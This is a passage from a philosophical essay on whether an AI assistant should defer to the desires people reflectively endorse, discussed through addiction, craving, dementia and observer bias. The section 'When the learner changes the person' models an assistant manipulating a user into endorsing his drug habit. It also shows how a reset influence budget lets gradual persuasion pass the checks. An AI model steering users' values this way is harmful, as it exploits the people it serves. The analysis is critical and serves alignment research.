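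The drawback is that the learner can no longer object to an endorsement the man acquired in a bad way. It would have to accept gladness induced by a hypnotist and the contentment of someone who has stopped hoping. Kennett and colleagues raise a related problem for Foddy and Savulescu, who say that some addicts may lack autonomy. Foddy and Savulescu also stay neutral between what people want at the moment of use and what they want on reflection, and if neither has priority, it is hard to see what impaired autonomy would consist of. The learner avoids this problem for the unwilling addict because it gives priority to reflection, but it does not avoid it for someone whose reflection has itself been affected.

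A learner could instead discount the endorsement if the drug produced it. Henden gives the most developed argument for doubting a willing addict's autonomy. He says most philosophers look for a conflict between what an addict does and what he truly wants, either at the same moment or over time, and conclude that the willing addict is autonomous because they find none. Henden thinks they should also ask how the addict's preferences were formed. Many addicts have trouble managing their feelings, which is called emotional dysregulation. If someone uses a drug to cope with distress, its emotional effects may gradually become central to his idea of a good life. He then takes it because he truly wants to, but the process that gave him this preference has interfered with his capacity to form preferences for himself.

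A woman might begin drinking at nineteen because it stops her panic attacks, never learn another way to calm down, and sincerely say at forty that her evenings with a bottle are the best part of her life. Her endorsement seems less authoritative than that of someone who could manage her feelings without alcohol and chose to drink anyway. Henden applies his account to addicts who are asked to join clinical research that would give them the drug they are addicted to, where eager agreement may be a poor sign that they are able to consent.

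This answer needs more evidence than a learner usually has. Henden limits his claim to severe addiction and leaves scientists to establish whether emotional dysregulation causes addiction, results from it or accompanies it. If the woman's panic came before the addiction, alcohol did not create her need for calm. She may then be right that nothing else she has tried works as well, and discounting her opinion would not give her another remedy.

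The incentive salience theory also doesn't show that drugs distort what people endorse. McConnell cites Dill and Holton when he suggests that surges of dopamine may make people evaluate a drug too favourably. But Dill and Holton mainly argue that these surges create desires independent of evaluation. Their theory explains very well why the unwilling addict craves a drug he thinks worthless. To explain why the willing addict thinks the drug valuable, we would also need an account of how craving changes judgement, and evidence that it had changed his judgement.

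It is also hard to define "produced by the drug" without discounting too much. The man would probably not endorse the drug if he had never taken it, but most parents would not value their particular children if they had never had them, and few people love opera before hearing any. An experience can reveal that something is good as well as make a person think so. The learner would need more specific evidence, for instance that the man calls the drug worthwhile only while it is in his system, or that he stopped valuing other things because he could no longer enjoy them. Kennett and colleagues describe research suggesting that repeated drug use blunts the pleasure of food, sex and company, sometimes for months or years after a person stops. If that has happened to him, his comparison is biased toward the drug because he enjoys the alternatives less than he otherwise would.

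The remaining possibility is to judge the willing addict's case by his welfare, whatever he endorses. People worry about him mainly because he may be shortening his life, losing his friends or missing pleasures he would have enjoyed more. Judging by welfare addresses those worries directly, and nobody has to establish where his opinion came from. It also gives the learner a reason not to act on every wish to lose a desire, since some of those wishes come from guilt about harmless pleasures.

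This answer doesn't always favour abstinence. Foddy and Savulescu distinguish the harm a drug does from the harm that law and stigma add. If the man's greatest risks come from contaminated supplies and the threat of prison, a clean, legal supply might do him more good than persuading him to stop. A hedonist would continue the drug if it gave him the best balance of pleasure over pain, though the interviews suggest people who expect this are often disappointed in the long run.

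But judging by welfare means giving up endorsement as the final standard. The learner then needs a theory of what makes a life go well, and such theories conflict on these cases. A hedonist and someone who values achievement could reach opposite conclusions about the same contented user. A learner with the authority to overrule him could also overrule a mountaineer, or a monk who fasts until he is ill. And a user who knows that the learner will act on its own view of his health has a reason to lie to it about what he uses.

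If the aim is only to find out what the man prefers, accepting his endorsement seems the best starting point. The learner should reject it only on particular evidence, beyond the addiction itself, that something has distorted his judgement, such as a false belief or a lost capacity to enjoy anything else. His welfare may still be a good reason not to supply him. If the assistant's designers decide that it should never order a drug that could kill him, they can defend the rule by pointing to the danger, without claiming that he never truly wanted the drug.

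## Are endorsed preferences stable enough to be a standard?

A learner that asks a person which desires he endorses may get a different answer if it asks again an hour later, rewords the question, gives him more time to think, or waits until his life has changed. Some changes don't count against the standard. Someone who stops endorsing light cigarettes when he learns how dangerous they are is reflecting as he should. The difficult cases are those where nothing about the change shows which answer to act on.

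### Endorsing a drug while craving it

Frankfurt's unwilling addict rejects his desire for the drug even as he takes it. But Neil Levy (2018), in *Addiction: The Belief Oscillation Hypothesis*, argues that in many real lapses, people who have sincerely resolved to abstain change their minds before they use, and at that moment judge that using is the best thing to do.

Levy points out that lapses often involve planning. Someone may invent an excuse for her family, find the money, and wait hours or days for the drug. An impulse could explain why she accepted a drink she was offered, but not a plan with several steps. Alcoholics also still respond to prices after a first drink, which suggests that they continue to weigh costs.

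Levy's explanation starts from experiments on monkeys. When a monkey received an unexpected squirt of fruit juice, dopamine in its midbrain spiked. Once it had learned that a light or a tone came before the juice, the spike came with the signal instead. He thinks these spikes occur when things are better than expected, and that they cause the brain to revise its picture of the world. Because addictive drugs raise dopamine directly, they can keep producing spikes long after the user knows what to expect.

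Suppose a woman who has given up alcohol runs into a friend she used to drink with. Seeing him makes an evening together more attractive, though she notices only that it would be fun to catch up. He takes her to their old bar, which has more reminders of drinking, and by ten o'clock she has decided that one drink is reasonable after a hard week. Levy calls this a "garden path". She does what she judges best at each step, so she has lost control of her judgement rather than her behaviour. A learner that asked her whether she endorsed drinking would get a sincere no at noon and a sincere yes at ten.

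Some experimental evidence suggests that craving changes what people value. Biernacki, Lopez-Guzman and colleagues (2021), in *A neuroeconomic signature of opioid craving*, studied 29 patients taking methadone, an opioid that doctors prescribe in place of heroin. The patients bid up to $15 for snacks and consumer goods, some of which reminded them of using drugs. Most bid in two sessions, one soon after a dose and one about 24 hours after a dose. When patients' craving rose, their bids rose more for the items they associated with drugs. In the main analysis, going from no craving to the maximum widened the gap between bids for the most and least drug-related items by about $1.20, a modest effect. The bids also don't show whether patients endorsed using heroin. In the group's earlier study of food cravings, half of the change in value wore off in less than an hour.

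Smokers' opinions of smoking also change during the day. In *Within-Day Dynamics of Self-Efficacy and Smoking Attitudes* (Rebar, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), 348 smokers rated smoking from 1 (bad) to 7 (good) after four or five of each day's cigarettes. Because they answered just after smoking, the ratings can't show how opinions during a craving compare with opinions in calm. On about 45 per cent of days the ratings drifted up or down, with an average gap of about 2.2 points between the day's highest and lowest. On another 28 per cent they hardly moved. But the smokers' motivation to quit was fairly steady within a day, and their average opinion of smoking was similar from one day to the next. A learner would therefore get a more stable answer from a week of ratings than from a single rating.

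Asking a smoker only once whether he intends to quit could make him look more contented with smoking than he is. In *Stable and momentary psychosocial correlates of everyday smoking*, only 25 per cent of participants said every time they were asked that they had no intention of quitting.

The Brains Blog's *The role of attentional biases in addictive decision-making* (2026) describes an alternative to Levy's account, in which a person may keep her considered judgement against using but fail to attend to it when she decides. The difference would matter to a learner that wanted to help the woman in the bar, because a reminder might be enough if she has only lost sight of her reasons. If she has changed her mind, she will reply that she remembers her reasons and that tonight is an exception.

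### Which moment should count?

Levy sides with the woman's judgement at noon. In Henden's summary, an earlier paper by Levy argues that addiction impairs autonomy by stopping people from acting on the long-standing preferences that unify their lives over time. Henden objects that nothing shows that the values a person had before the addiction are more central than those she has acquired since. After fifteen years, the woman's days may be organised around drinking, and she may have met most of her friends through it. Some people's preference for a drug never fluctuates, and Levy accepts that addiction does not impair their autonomy. So when both preferences are old, their age can't settle which moment's preference counts as the true one.

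The cause of the change of mind is a better guide. The woman has responded to a reason if she drinks because her doctor has told her that an occasional glass will do her no harm, but she has learned nothing new about drinking if she drinks because she has walked into a familiar bar. Her noon judgement also took evenings like this one into account, since she made the resolution in order to get through them. At noon she could see that her exception for a hard week would apply to most weeks.

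Calm judgements are not necessarily more reliable. Someone who has not felt withdrawal for months may have forgotten how bad it is, and may resolve too easily to go through it again. A woman who thinks of leaving her husband only when she is angry may be noticing something about her marriage that she avoids at other times. The learner needs evidence beyond strong feeling that something distorted the judgement.

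Levy's proposed mechanism would be evidence of this kind, but he is cautious about it. Some research found that cues for drugs and for other rewards produced dopamine responses of similar size. If that is generally true, he says, the shifts in addiction are like those in ordinary weakness of will, and something else must explain what makes addiction a disorder.

Even so, a learner can choose when to ask. Levy argues in *Addiction, Autonomy, and Informed Consent* that addicted people choose against their genuine preferences only in certain circumstances. Research and treatment programmes don't recreate those circumstances, so he sees no reason to think addicted people cannot consent to them. A shopping assistant could similarly ask a customer about next month's alcohol on a quiet morning rather than while they are looking at wine.

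### Answers that depend on the question

Preferences can also change for reasons other than craving. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examine the ratings developers use to train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They argue that people often have no preference until someone asks for one. Some raters then answer more or less at random, while others construct a preference from whatever considerations come to mind.

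In one collection of ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges where the same person had rated both. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20 per cent of the pairs. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 once and 54 another time. The researchers think the first person had no real preference about a routine greeting. The second may have constructed a preference, since a neutral answer can seem balanced or evasive depending on what the rater has in mind.

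In a second collection, people rated how harmful various requests to a language model were. When two requests differed only in wording, 71 per cent of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other, but 17 per cent were more than 30 points apart. Carelessness probably explains some of the inconsistency, though Ghafouri and colleagues report that it persisted among people who passed attention checks.

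Most smokers care more about their smoking than about a chatbot's greeting, so their opinions of it should be steadier. But few have considered whether they endorse the desire to smoke. A drug user who has never thought about his craving would have to form an answer on the spot. That answer could still be useful, because it may draw on considerations he cares about, and the standard of hypothetical endorsement even requires him to make a new judgement. But he might reach opposite conclusions depending on whether he was asked "Are you content with your habit?" or "Would you rather not have this craving?"

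Ghafouri and colleagues suggest some tests for a genuine preference. The person should give the same answer at different times and to equivalent questions, the answer should fit with related attitudes, and it should predict what the person does. The last test has to be applied carefully, because an unwilling addict's rejection of his craving does not predict that he will abstain, though it might predict other behaviour, such as asking a friend to look after his money.

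People also defend choices they never made. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the original experiment on "choice blindness", which Petter Johansson and colleagues published in 2005. Participants looked at photographs of two female faces and chose the more attractive one. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked for their reasons, but in 3 of the 15 rounds used a card trick to hand them the rejected one instead. Participants failed to notice 87 per cent of these swaps at the time. Some justified their choice by citing features that only the rejected face had.

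*Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that when people were asked to explain a choice that had been secretly swapped for another, their reasons did not differ significantly from those they gave for their real choices on measures such as certainty, detail and emotion. *Magic on the Menu* describes a version in which supermarket customers tasted two jams or teas and then tried their favourite again, after the researchers had secretly turned a double-ended jar upside down so that customers got the other one. Other experiments used political and moral opinions, and some participants reversed moral attitudes they had stated moments earlier.

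These experiments do not show that people have no preferences. The two faces may be almost equally attractive, or a participant may be too polite to accuse the experimenter of a mistake. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* reports evidence from behaviour and pupil size that participants can detect a swap without reporting it. Still, a fluent explanation is weak evidence that someone holds the attitude he is explaining. If a learner told a smoker "last month you said you were glad to smoke", he might agree and give reasons, even if he had said the opposite. In some studies, people's later preferences also moved towards the choice that the experimenter had falsely attributed to them, so showing someone a faulty record of what he endorsed could lead him to adopt the recorded view.

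### Does thinking longer help?

The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler found in 1991 that giving reasons can make people's judgements worse. They had 49 students taste five strawberry jams of very different quality, according to expert tasters at *Consumer Reports*. Some students rated the jams straight away, while the others first wrote down why they liked or disliked each one. The first group's ratings had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.11 for the second group's.

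Agreement with experts is a questionable measure, since a student might reasonably prefer a jam that experts dislike. In 1993 Wilson and colleagues instead measured participants' own satisfaction. Students chose a poster to take home, a reproduction of a painting or a humorous picture. About a third of those who first analysed their reasons took a humorous poster, compared with roughly one in twenty of the others. When the researchers telephoned a few weeks later, the students who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied with their posters.

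Wilson's explanation is that people give the reasons that are easiest to put into words, then adjust their preference to fit. It is easier to say why a picture is funny than why one likes a Monet. The same could happen to someone asked to justify an evening of drinking or a walk by the sea. The studies had fewer than 50 people each, so the size of the effects is uncertain. A later study by John McMackin and Paul Slovic found a similar effect when people judged advertisements, but giving reasons improved their answers on a task that called for analysis.

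Reflection fared better in other experiments. Daniel Benjamin, Mark Fontana and Miles Kimball asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical investment choices for retirement. They then showed the students where their choices conflicted with one another or with basic principles of rational choice, and let them reconsider. On average, the revised choices were more consistent with most of the principles.

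The students may have changed their answers because they thought the researchers wanted them to. Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck addressed this possibility in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022). They first paid people to say which rules they wanted their choices to follow. One rule was transitivity, which says that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Participants then chose between lotteries. If a choice broke a rule they had adopted, they could change the choice, give up the rule or leave the conflict as it was. Most people wanted to follow the standard rules, and many revised their choices to fit them.

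The two sets of results are compatible. Someone who chooses inconsistent lotteries has broken a rule she accepts, and thinking can reveal this, whereas liking a jam breaks no rule. Desires for drugs can raise both sorts of question. A man who has resolved to drink only at weekends can see that drinking on a Tuesday breaks his rule. But asking whether weekend drinking is a good part of his life is more like the question about the posters, and listing many reasons may not improve his answer.

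A person may revise a preference after careful thought without correcting a mistake. Ertemel (2026), in *Directional Revision under Two-Horizon Deliberation*, models a person who learns nothing new but is prompted to think harder about one kind of consequence, such as long-run welfare. In the model, this can reverse a choice between two options only in favour of the one with better long-run consequences. Prompting the person to think harder about present enjoyment would instead reverse choices in favour of enjoyment. So a learner that asks a smoker to reflect has to decide what the smoker should reflect on, and a questionnaire about lung disease will tend to produce fewer willing smokers than one about pleasure.

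### Lives that change what people value

Some experiences change people so much that they afterward judge the experience by values it gave them. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines that you could become a vampire. Your friends who have already done it love their new lives and tell you that a human being can't understand what it is like. You can't know what you would be choosing, and the choice would also change what you care about. Paul thinks that having a first child is like this in both respects.

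Suppose all your friends have become vampires and endorse the change. Their endorsement doesn't show that you should join them, because becoming vampires may have caused it. Your present reluctance doesn't show that you should refuse, since you have never been a vampire. A learner that followed your current preferences would keep you human, but if it changed you first and consulted you afterwards, your new preferences would support the change. Paul suggests choosing partly on whether you want to discover what the new life and its preferences would be like. That gives people a way to decide, but a learner can't use it unless it has learned how much they value discovery.

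Sobel argued in 1994 that there may be no single viewpoint from which an adviser could know what both lives are like and compare them, for the same reason that Nora the smoker can't find out what it is like never to have smoked. An adviser with vivid memories of life in Paris could not feel at home in an isolated religious community the way someone who has never imagined living otherwise can. Sobel considers making the adviser forget each life before living the next, then restoring all the memories at the end. But the adviser would still have to judge all the lives at once, and her judgement may depend on how she reacts to such a strange experience.

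Rosati adds that people need particular traits to appreciate particular lives. A shy scholar and a gregarious politician notice and enjoy different things, and one person can't fully have both temperaments. If the adviser had a third temperament that let her appreciate every life, it would be unclear why the scholar should accept her verdict.

More information may not make different judgements converge. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers idealised versions of a person who have reflected in different but equally reasonable ways and reached different conclusions. One might have read the Stoics before the Romantics, and another might have read them in the opposite order. The person could ask which kind of reflection he trusts most, but his present attitudes may conflict or may not single one out. Carlsmith concludes that people sometimes have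 to decide what to become, because there is no answer to discover.

These arguments are strongest for choices between whole ways of life. They give a learner little reason to doubt that an unwilling addict wants to lose his craving, since he has usually lived both with and without the drug, and reasonable versions of him would probably agree. They matter more for the willing addict, because years of drug use may have given him the values that lead him to approve of it.

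### When the learner changes the person

A learner that recommends, reminds and persuades can itself cause a change in values. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Micah Carroll and colleagues model this possibility. Standard reinforcement learning gives the person one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues let it vary over time. If θₜ stands for the person's standards at time t, the system's action can affect both the next situation and θₜ₊₁. Designers then have to decide which standards to use when they add up the rewards:

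by his original standards: Σ R(θ₀, sₜ, aₜ)

by his standards at each moment: Σ R(θₜ, sₜ, aₜ)

by his final standards: Σ R(θ_T, sₜ, aₜ)

Here sₜ is the situation at time t, aₜ is what the system does, and T is the end of the period.

An invented example shows how much depends on this decision. A man who hates his drug habit values each day of use at −2 and each day of abstinence at 1. If he became glad of the habit, he would value use at 3 and abstinence at −1. Over ten days, an assistant can do nothing, help him abstain, or persuade him on the first day to be glad of the habit, in which case his attitude changes from the second day.

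| | Do nothing | Help him abstain | Make him glad of the habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days of use | 9 | 3 | 10 |
| Total by his original standards | −17 | 1 | −20 |
| Total by his standards each day | −17 | 1 | 25 |
| Total by his final standards | −17 | 1 | 30 |

Helping him is the better choice only by his original standards. An assistant that maximised his approval, either each day or at the end, would make him a willing addict.

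His original standards are not always the right ones. A system that never departed from them would hold a man of forty to the opinions he had at twenty. Carroll and colleagues also consider a cautious rule that permits an action only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of standards the person could have. Persuasion fails by his original standards, since −20 is worse than −17. Helping him fails too, because of an attitude he does not have and may never have. If he were glad of the habit, he would value the ten days with help at 3 × 3 − 7 = 2, and the ten days without it at 9 × 3 − 1 = 26. Inaction always passes, because it can't be worse than itself.

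Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think that this rule is too conservative, and that systems cannot avoid influencing people's preferences anyway. They propose to let a system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being within limits on how it may change him. One limit is reflective endorsement. They write τ for the whole history of the person and the system, and D for how dissatisfied the person at the end would be with that history:

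D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

A person's dissatisfaction is high if, by the standards he ends up with, he would prefer some readily available revision of what happened. The number ε is the amount of dissatisfaction the designers will tolerate.

On its own, this test can be passed by changing the man's standards. Let D be how much worse the actual history is than the best of the three in the table, by his final standards. If the assistant does nothing, D is 1 − (−17) = 18, so inaction fails unless ε is large. If it helps him abstain, D is 0. If it makes him glad of the habit, D is also 0, because by the end he would not want anything to have gone differently. The test therefore passes both an assistant that serves his standards and one that replaces them. Endorsement under hypnosis has the same weakness, but here the system also has an incentive to change what the man endorses.

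Kanwal and Tran add a limit on influence. They compare the person's expected preferences at each time with those he would have had under a baseline, such as minimal intervention. With Δ(t) for the difference at time t, the system must satisfy

Σ Δ(t) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ for every t

where B limits the total and δ limits the change at any one time. Suppose we score the man's attitude from 0 (he hates the habit) to 1 (he is glad of it), and set B at 2 and δ at 0.2. Sudden persuasion puts him 1 point from the baseline for nine days, so it breaks both limits. An assistant that moved him by 0.01 a day would stay under δ for weeks, but its total would pass 2 on the twentieth day. If the designers started a new budget every ten days, however, and took the man as he then was for the new baseline, the assistant could bring him round completely in 100 days without breaking either limit.

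The size of a change also does not show whether it is for the better. An assistant that gradually freed the man from his craving might use up as much of the budget as one that made him glad of it. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is useful against manipulation but insufficient for addiction, where the person may need help to regain his agency.

Their other limits close the loophole only partly. The system must not be expected to increase the person's factual errors, which rules out lying to him about the drug, but it might still win him over by introducing him to cheerful users. The system must also avoid lasting conflict among his wants, goals, commitments and values, but making an unwilling addict willing is an effective way to end such a conflict. Probably the most useful addition is that a system unsure what someone wants should preserve his ability to shape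 his own future. Encouraging an addiction usually reduces that ability. Kanwal and Tran present their proposal as a sketch and leave open how to measure preferences, where to set the limits and which baseline to use, so the protection depends mostly on choices that designers have yet to make.

### Acting on answers that may change

One remedy for instability is to require the same answer on several occasions, which would screen out most whims, careless ratings and effects of wording. Rebar and colleagues found steady daily averages, which suggest that many smokers could meet this requirement. A simple majority of answers would not be enough, because a man who craves a drug for ten of his sixteen waking hours, and endorses it whenever he craves it, will favour the drug in most of his answers. The learner would have to sample different conditions, not just different times. Repeating the question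 also can't reveal a constant influence, such as a persuasive assistant that he talks to every day.

Another remedy is to act only where different versions of the person agree. Ertemel's model shows how this could leave something useful to do. Suppose a drug user now ranks a clean supply first, a contaminated supply second and abstinence third. For his long-run health, the order is abstinence, clean supply, contaminated supply. Thinking harder about his health could move abstinence up his ranking, but it could not put the contaminated supply above the clean one, since the clean one is better by both orderings. Only three of the six possible rankings remain:

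1. clean supply, contaminated supply, abstinence
2. clean supply, abstinence, contaminated supply
3. abstinence, clean supply, contaminated supply

The learner does not know whether he would choose abstinence or the clean supply after more thought, but it can already warn him about a contaminated batch. The method works well here because the model limits which versions of him count. When Carroll and colleagues' cautious rule gave every possible version a veto, the assistant could not even help a man who hated his habit. A designer who wants a less cautious rule has to exclude some versions, for instance those that exist only because the system created them, and justify each exclusion.

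A learner can also prefer choices that people can undo, so that they lose little if they change their minds. It might order a week's supply instead of a year's, or suggest a month without cigarettes before an expensive treatment. But reversibility can defeat the purpose of a commitment. A woman who asks an assistant at noon to refuse her orders for wine that evening does not want to be able to cancel the instruction at ten. The assistant could respect both her resolution and her right to abandon it by refusing at ten and lifting the block the next day if she still wanted it to. She would go without wine for one night, whereas letting her cancel immediately would defeat the whole resolution.

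Delay doesn't help when waiting has permanent effects. A woman of forty-three who can't decide whether to have a child does not keep both options open by waiting five years. She might endorse either life once she was living it, so a learner could not use her future endorsement to choose for her. It could tell her what is known about her chances at each age and put her in touch with people who chose differently.

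## Does the standard favour reflective people and respectable desires?

A learner that follows reflective endorsement gives the most weight to people who think about their desires and can say what they concluded. Critics may call this elitist for several reasons. People who reflect little, or in ways others don't recognise, may have no influence on what it learns. Observers who have to guess what someone endorses may attribute their own values to that person. People may also claim respectable wishes they don't have, in which case the learner would act on wishes that only make them look good.

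### People without second-order volitions

A three-year-old wants her toy rabbit at bedtime and cries if she can't have it. She has no view about whether that desire should move her, so on Frankfurt's definitions she is a wanton. A learner that served only endorsed desires would have no reason to bring her the rabbit. Asking what she would endorse if she could reflect like an adult would not help, because an adult might not want a toy rabbit.

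Dementia is a harder case, because the person used to have settled views. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed it in *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986) and later in his book *Life's Dominion* (1993). He distinguished a person's interest in having pleasant experiences from her "critical interests", which concern what makes her life good as a whole. His best-known example is Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. Andrew Firlik, a medical student, had met her and written about her. According to *Advance Directives*, she painted the same picture every day and read her mystery novel in seemingly random order. Firlik thought her remarkably happy. Dworkin asks us to suppose that, years before her illness, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other serious illness if she became demented. He argues that doctors should follow it, because she was able to form critical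 interests when she signed it and no longer is.

Jaworska (1999), in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, argues that not everyone with dementia has lost this ability. Many can still value things, which is more than wanting them. Someone who values an activity thinks it worth doing, takes pride in doing it well and would think it a loss to stop caring about it. She can do all this without remembering her past or having a view of her life as a whole. One of Jaworska's examples is Dr B, an Alzheimer's patient who was proud to be helping a psychologist with a research project and looked down on the games at his day centre.

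On Jaworska's account, a learner can look for signs of valuing besides what people say about their desires. Suppose one resident of a care home asks for ice cream whenever he sees it. Another insists on laying the table for everyone, straightens the forks and is upset for an hour if a nurse does it first. Neither could answer a question about second-order desires, but the woman clearly values laying the table. The learner should still bring the man his ice cream, since it is harmless and he likes it. The difference between wanting and valuing matters when a present wish conflicts with something else, such as a wish from earlier in the person's life.

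Suppose a man who ate no meat for forty years on principle now has dementia and asks for sausages. *Remaining True to Ourselves* discusses the view that if a person can still value things, their present perspective counts in its own right, and it favours settling such conflicts case by case. *Advance Directives* recommends that carers look for the man's authentic preference, using a version of John Christman's test of whether a person would feel alienated from a desire. The result may depend on when in his life we imagine him taking the test, since he would have been horrified by the sausages at sixty but is looking forward to them at eighty. His old principle has a good claim to prevail if he only likes the taste, but a much weaker one if he has come to care about eating what everyone else at the table eats.

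Stout (2018), in *Autism, Metacognition, and the Deep Self*, argues against theories that hold people responsible for what comes from their "deep self" and say that only people who can reflect on their own mental states have one. He cites evidence that autistic people have striking difficulties with this kind of reflection, so the theories would give an implausible account of their responsibility. He concludes that having a deep self does not require the ability to reflect in this way.

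His conclusion may be right, but the evidence needs careful interpretation. In *What Do Philosophers Talk About When They Talk About Autism?*, LaCroix, Amero and Sidloski (2025) reviewed the philosophical literature and found that much of it treats autism uncritically. Having difficulty with a laboratory test of self-knowledge is also very different from having no opinion about one's own desires. An autistic man may be unable to say what he felt at a party and still be certain that he would never want to lose his interest in railway timetables.

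The listener may also contribute to the misunderstanding. *In Defense of the Double Empathy Problem Hypothesis* (Bollen and van Grunsven, 2025) supports the "double empathy" hypothesis that autistic and non-autistic people have trouble understanding each other. A learner that had mostly seen how non-autistic people talk about their desires might miss an autistic person's endorsement and conclude that he had none.

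When a learner finds no second-order volition, it should first check whether it asked in a way the person could answer. Offering him a choice between pictures, or asking someone who knows him well, may reveal more than an interview. If he has none, the learner can serve what he cares about or, where he cares about nothing in particular, what he wants. It still has to protect him from serious harm, as parents do when a toddler wants to drink bleach, and that protection rests on a view of his welfare, not on anything he endorses. If the person is a child, the learner's designers also have a reason to leave her room to form her own views later.

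This concession is significant because it makes endorsement only one source of authority among several. But it doesn't show that endorsement is unimportant for people who have it. An unwilling addict still rejects his craving, even if a three-year-old couldn't do the same.

### Whose values do observers see?

A learner often has to rely on guesses about what people endorse, made by human annotators or by a model trained on their labels. Psychologists have studied the closely related judgements that observers make about someone's "true self".

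Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) gave 130 people short descriptions of someone who used to behave one way and now behaves another. The changes were for the better, for the worse, or neutral, such as coming to prefer a different kind of computer. Participants said whether each change came from the person's true self, from a "surface self" learned from society, or from neither. They saw the true self more often in changes for the better. In a second experiment, with 201 people, liberals and conservatives each tended to see the true self in changes that fitted their own politics.

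These samples were fairly small, so Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated both experiments with 803 Americans. On a nine-point scale of how true people were being to themselves after the change, good changes averaged 6.81, neutral ones 5.74 and bad ones 5.23. The gap was largest for alcoholism. About 65 per cent of participants attributed the change to the true self when the person stopped drinking, compared with about 35 per cent when the person started. But when participants had to choose between the two selves, they attributed a boss's change for the worse to the true self more often than a change for the better.

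The second experiment produced a much larger effect than the original. Lee and Feldman report these averages for how far the change showed a true self emerging:

| | Change towards liberal values | Change towards conservative values |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal participants (414) | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| Conservative participants (218) | 5.57 | 6.63 |

Over the whole sample, liberal changes averaged 5.88 and conservative ones 5.51, but the sample contained nearly twice as many liberals as conservatives. If we weight the two groups equally and leave out everyone else, the averages are 5.84 and 5.76, so most of the gap disappears. A company that hired annotators from the same pool could mistake the annotators' politics for a fact about the people they were describing.

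The descriptions in these experiments did not mention what the person thought of his own desires. Newman and colleagues came closer to Frankfurt's question in a third experiment, about a man who believed that homosexuality was wrong but wanted to sleep with men. Liberals were more likely to attribute his desire to his true self, while conservatives were more likely to attribute his belief to it. Joshua Knobe, one of the three researchers, has discussed a real man in a similar position, Mark Pierpont. The Dish's *The True Self* (2011) quotes a reply from the writer Noah Millman, who would bet that Pierpont sees the real Pierpont as "the one in conflict". If Millman is right, an observer who picks either the desire or the belief as the real Pierpont has misunderstood him.

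Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, uses these findings to criticise the philosophers' favourite example. Sandra craves heroin and wishes she didn't, and most people feel that the craving is not part of her true self. Philosophers say this is because she rejects it. Knobe thinks people are reacting to heroin itself. In his reversed version, Sandra is repelled by heroin but wishes she weren't, because her friends use it and she wants to fit in. She now rejects her aversion, yet few people would say the aversion isn't really hers.

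Knobe then describes a case in which neither desire is disreputable. A student is drawn to one subject and stays up at night reading about it, but whenever she thinks it over, she concludes that she should study another. He says most people see her true self in the desire she keeps having, not the one she endorses.

Neither case is a perfect test. In the reversed case, Sandra wants to want heroin only to keep her friends, so she resembles someone offered £1,000 to prefer tea. A closer reversal would have her admire a heroin user's life for its own sake. In the student's case, readers may imagine that her parents chose the sensible subject for her. Frankfurt could also say that he was explaining the will and not what ordinary people mean by "true self". Still, Knobe's warning matters, because much of the appeal of endorsement as a standard comes from examples about addicts. Someone who finds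 it obvious that a learner should side with the unwilling addict's wish to quit may not find it as obvious that the learner should side with the desire the student endorses.

The same bias affects other judgements that a learner might collect. Newman, De Freitas and Knobe report in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (2015) that observers' moral views influence whether they think someone values a thing, is happy or has shown weakness of will. An annotator who disapproves of gambling may therefore label spending on bets as a lapse and the same pattern of spending on a garden as a passion.

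Suppose that, of 1,000 heavy drinkers, 600 would reject their craving after thinking it over and 400 would endorse it. Annotators correctly identify 90 per cent of the first group, but because they disapprove of drinking, they also mark half of the second group as wanting to stop. A learner would then be trained on labels that count 540 + 200 = 740 people as unwilling, although 200 of them, more than a quarter, would endorse their craving. Hiring more annotators with the same values wouldn't reveal the mistake, since they would agree with one another.

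Designers can test a model for bias towards respectable desires by giving it pairs of descriptions that differ only in whether the person wants to gamble or garden, and comparing its predictions of whether the person endorses that desire. A difference alone would not prove bias, because more people probably reject a wish to gamble than a wish to garden. The designers would also have to compare the predictions with what gamblers and gardeners say about themselves. That is a good reason to ask people directly wherever possible, provided they answer honestly.

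### Is wanting to quit just a respectable thing to say?

In "The Economics of Szasz" (2006), the economist Bryan Caplan applies ordinary economics to the ideas of Thomas Szasz, a psychiatrist who thought mental illness was a myth. Economists distinguish a person's preferences from the constraints on what he can do, such as his income or a broken leg. Caplan tells them apart by asking whether the person would act differently with a gun to his head. Paralysis is a constraint because a paralysed man could not walk even then. A heavy drinker could put down the glass, so Caplan counts his drinking as a preference, though an unusual one.

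Caplan attributes addicts' talk of wanting to quit to social desirability bias, people's tendency to give answers that make them look good. Foddy and Savulescu similarly attribute it to stigma. On this view, most addicts who seem unwilling are actually willing.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied in "Contra Caplan on Mental Illness" (2015), and again in 2020 after Caplan had answered him. He argues that Caplan's distinction fails even for physical illness. Someone in bed with flu could usually go to work if forced to at gunpoint, but it would be strange to conclude that she merely has a strong preference for lying down. Alexander also thinks that "preference" covers both urges and goals, so a man with an itchy rash can have an urge to scratch it and a goal of leaving it alone. He points out that many people not only say they want to change but also make sacrifices to get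 treatment.

Alexander's point about the flu seems decisive against using the gun test to find out what someone endorses. The test shows that a person can respond to a huge incentive, which both the willing and the unwilling addict might do. But his point doesn't refute the charge that people profess goals for show. A drinker could have an urge, face no constraint, and still be lying about his goals.

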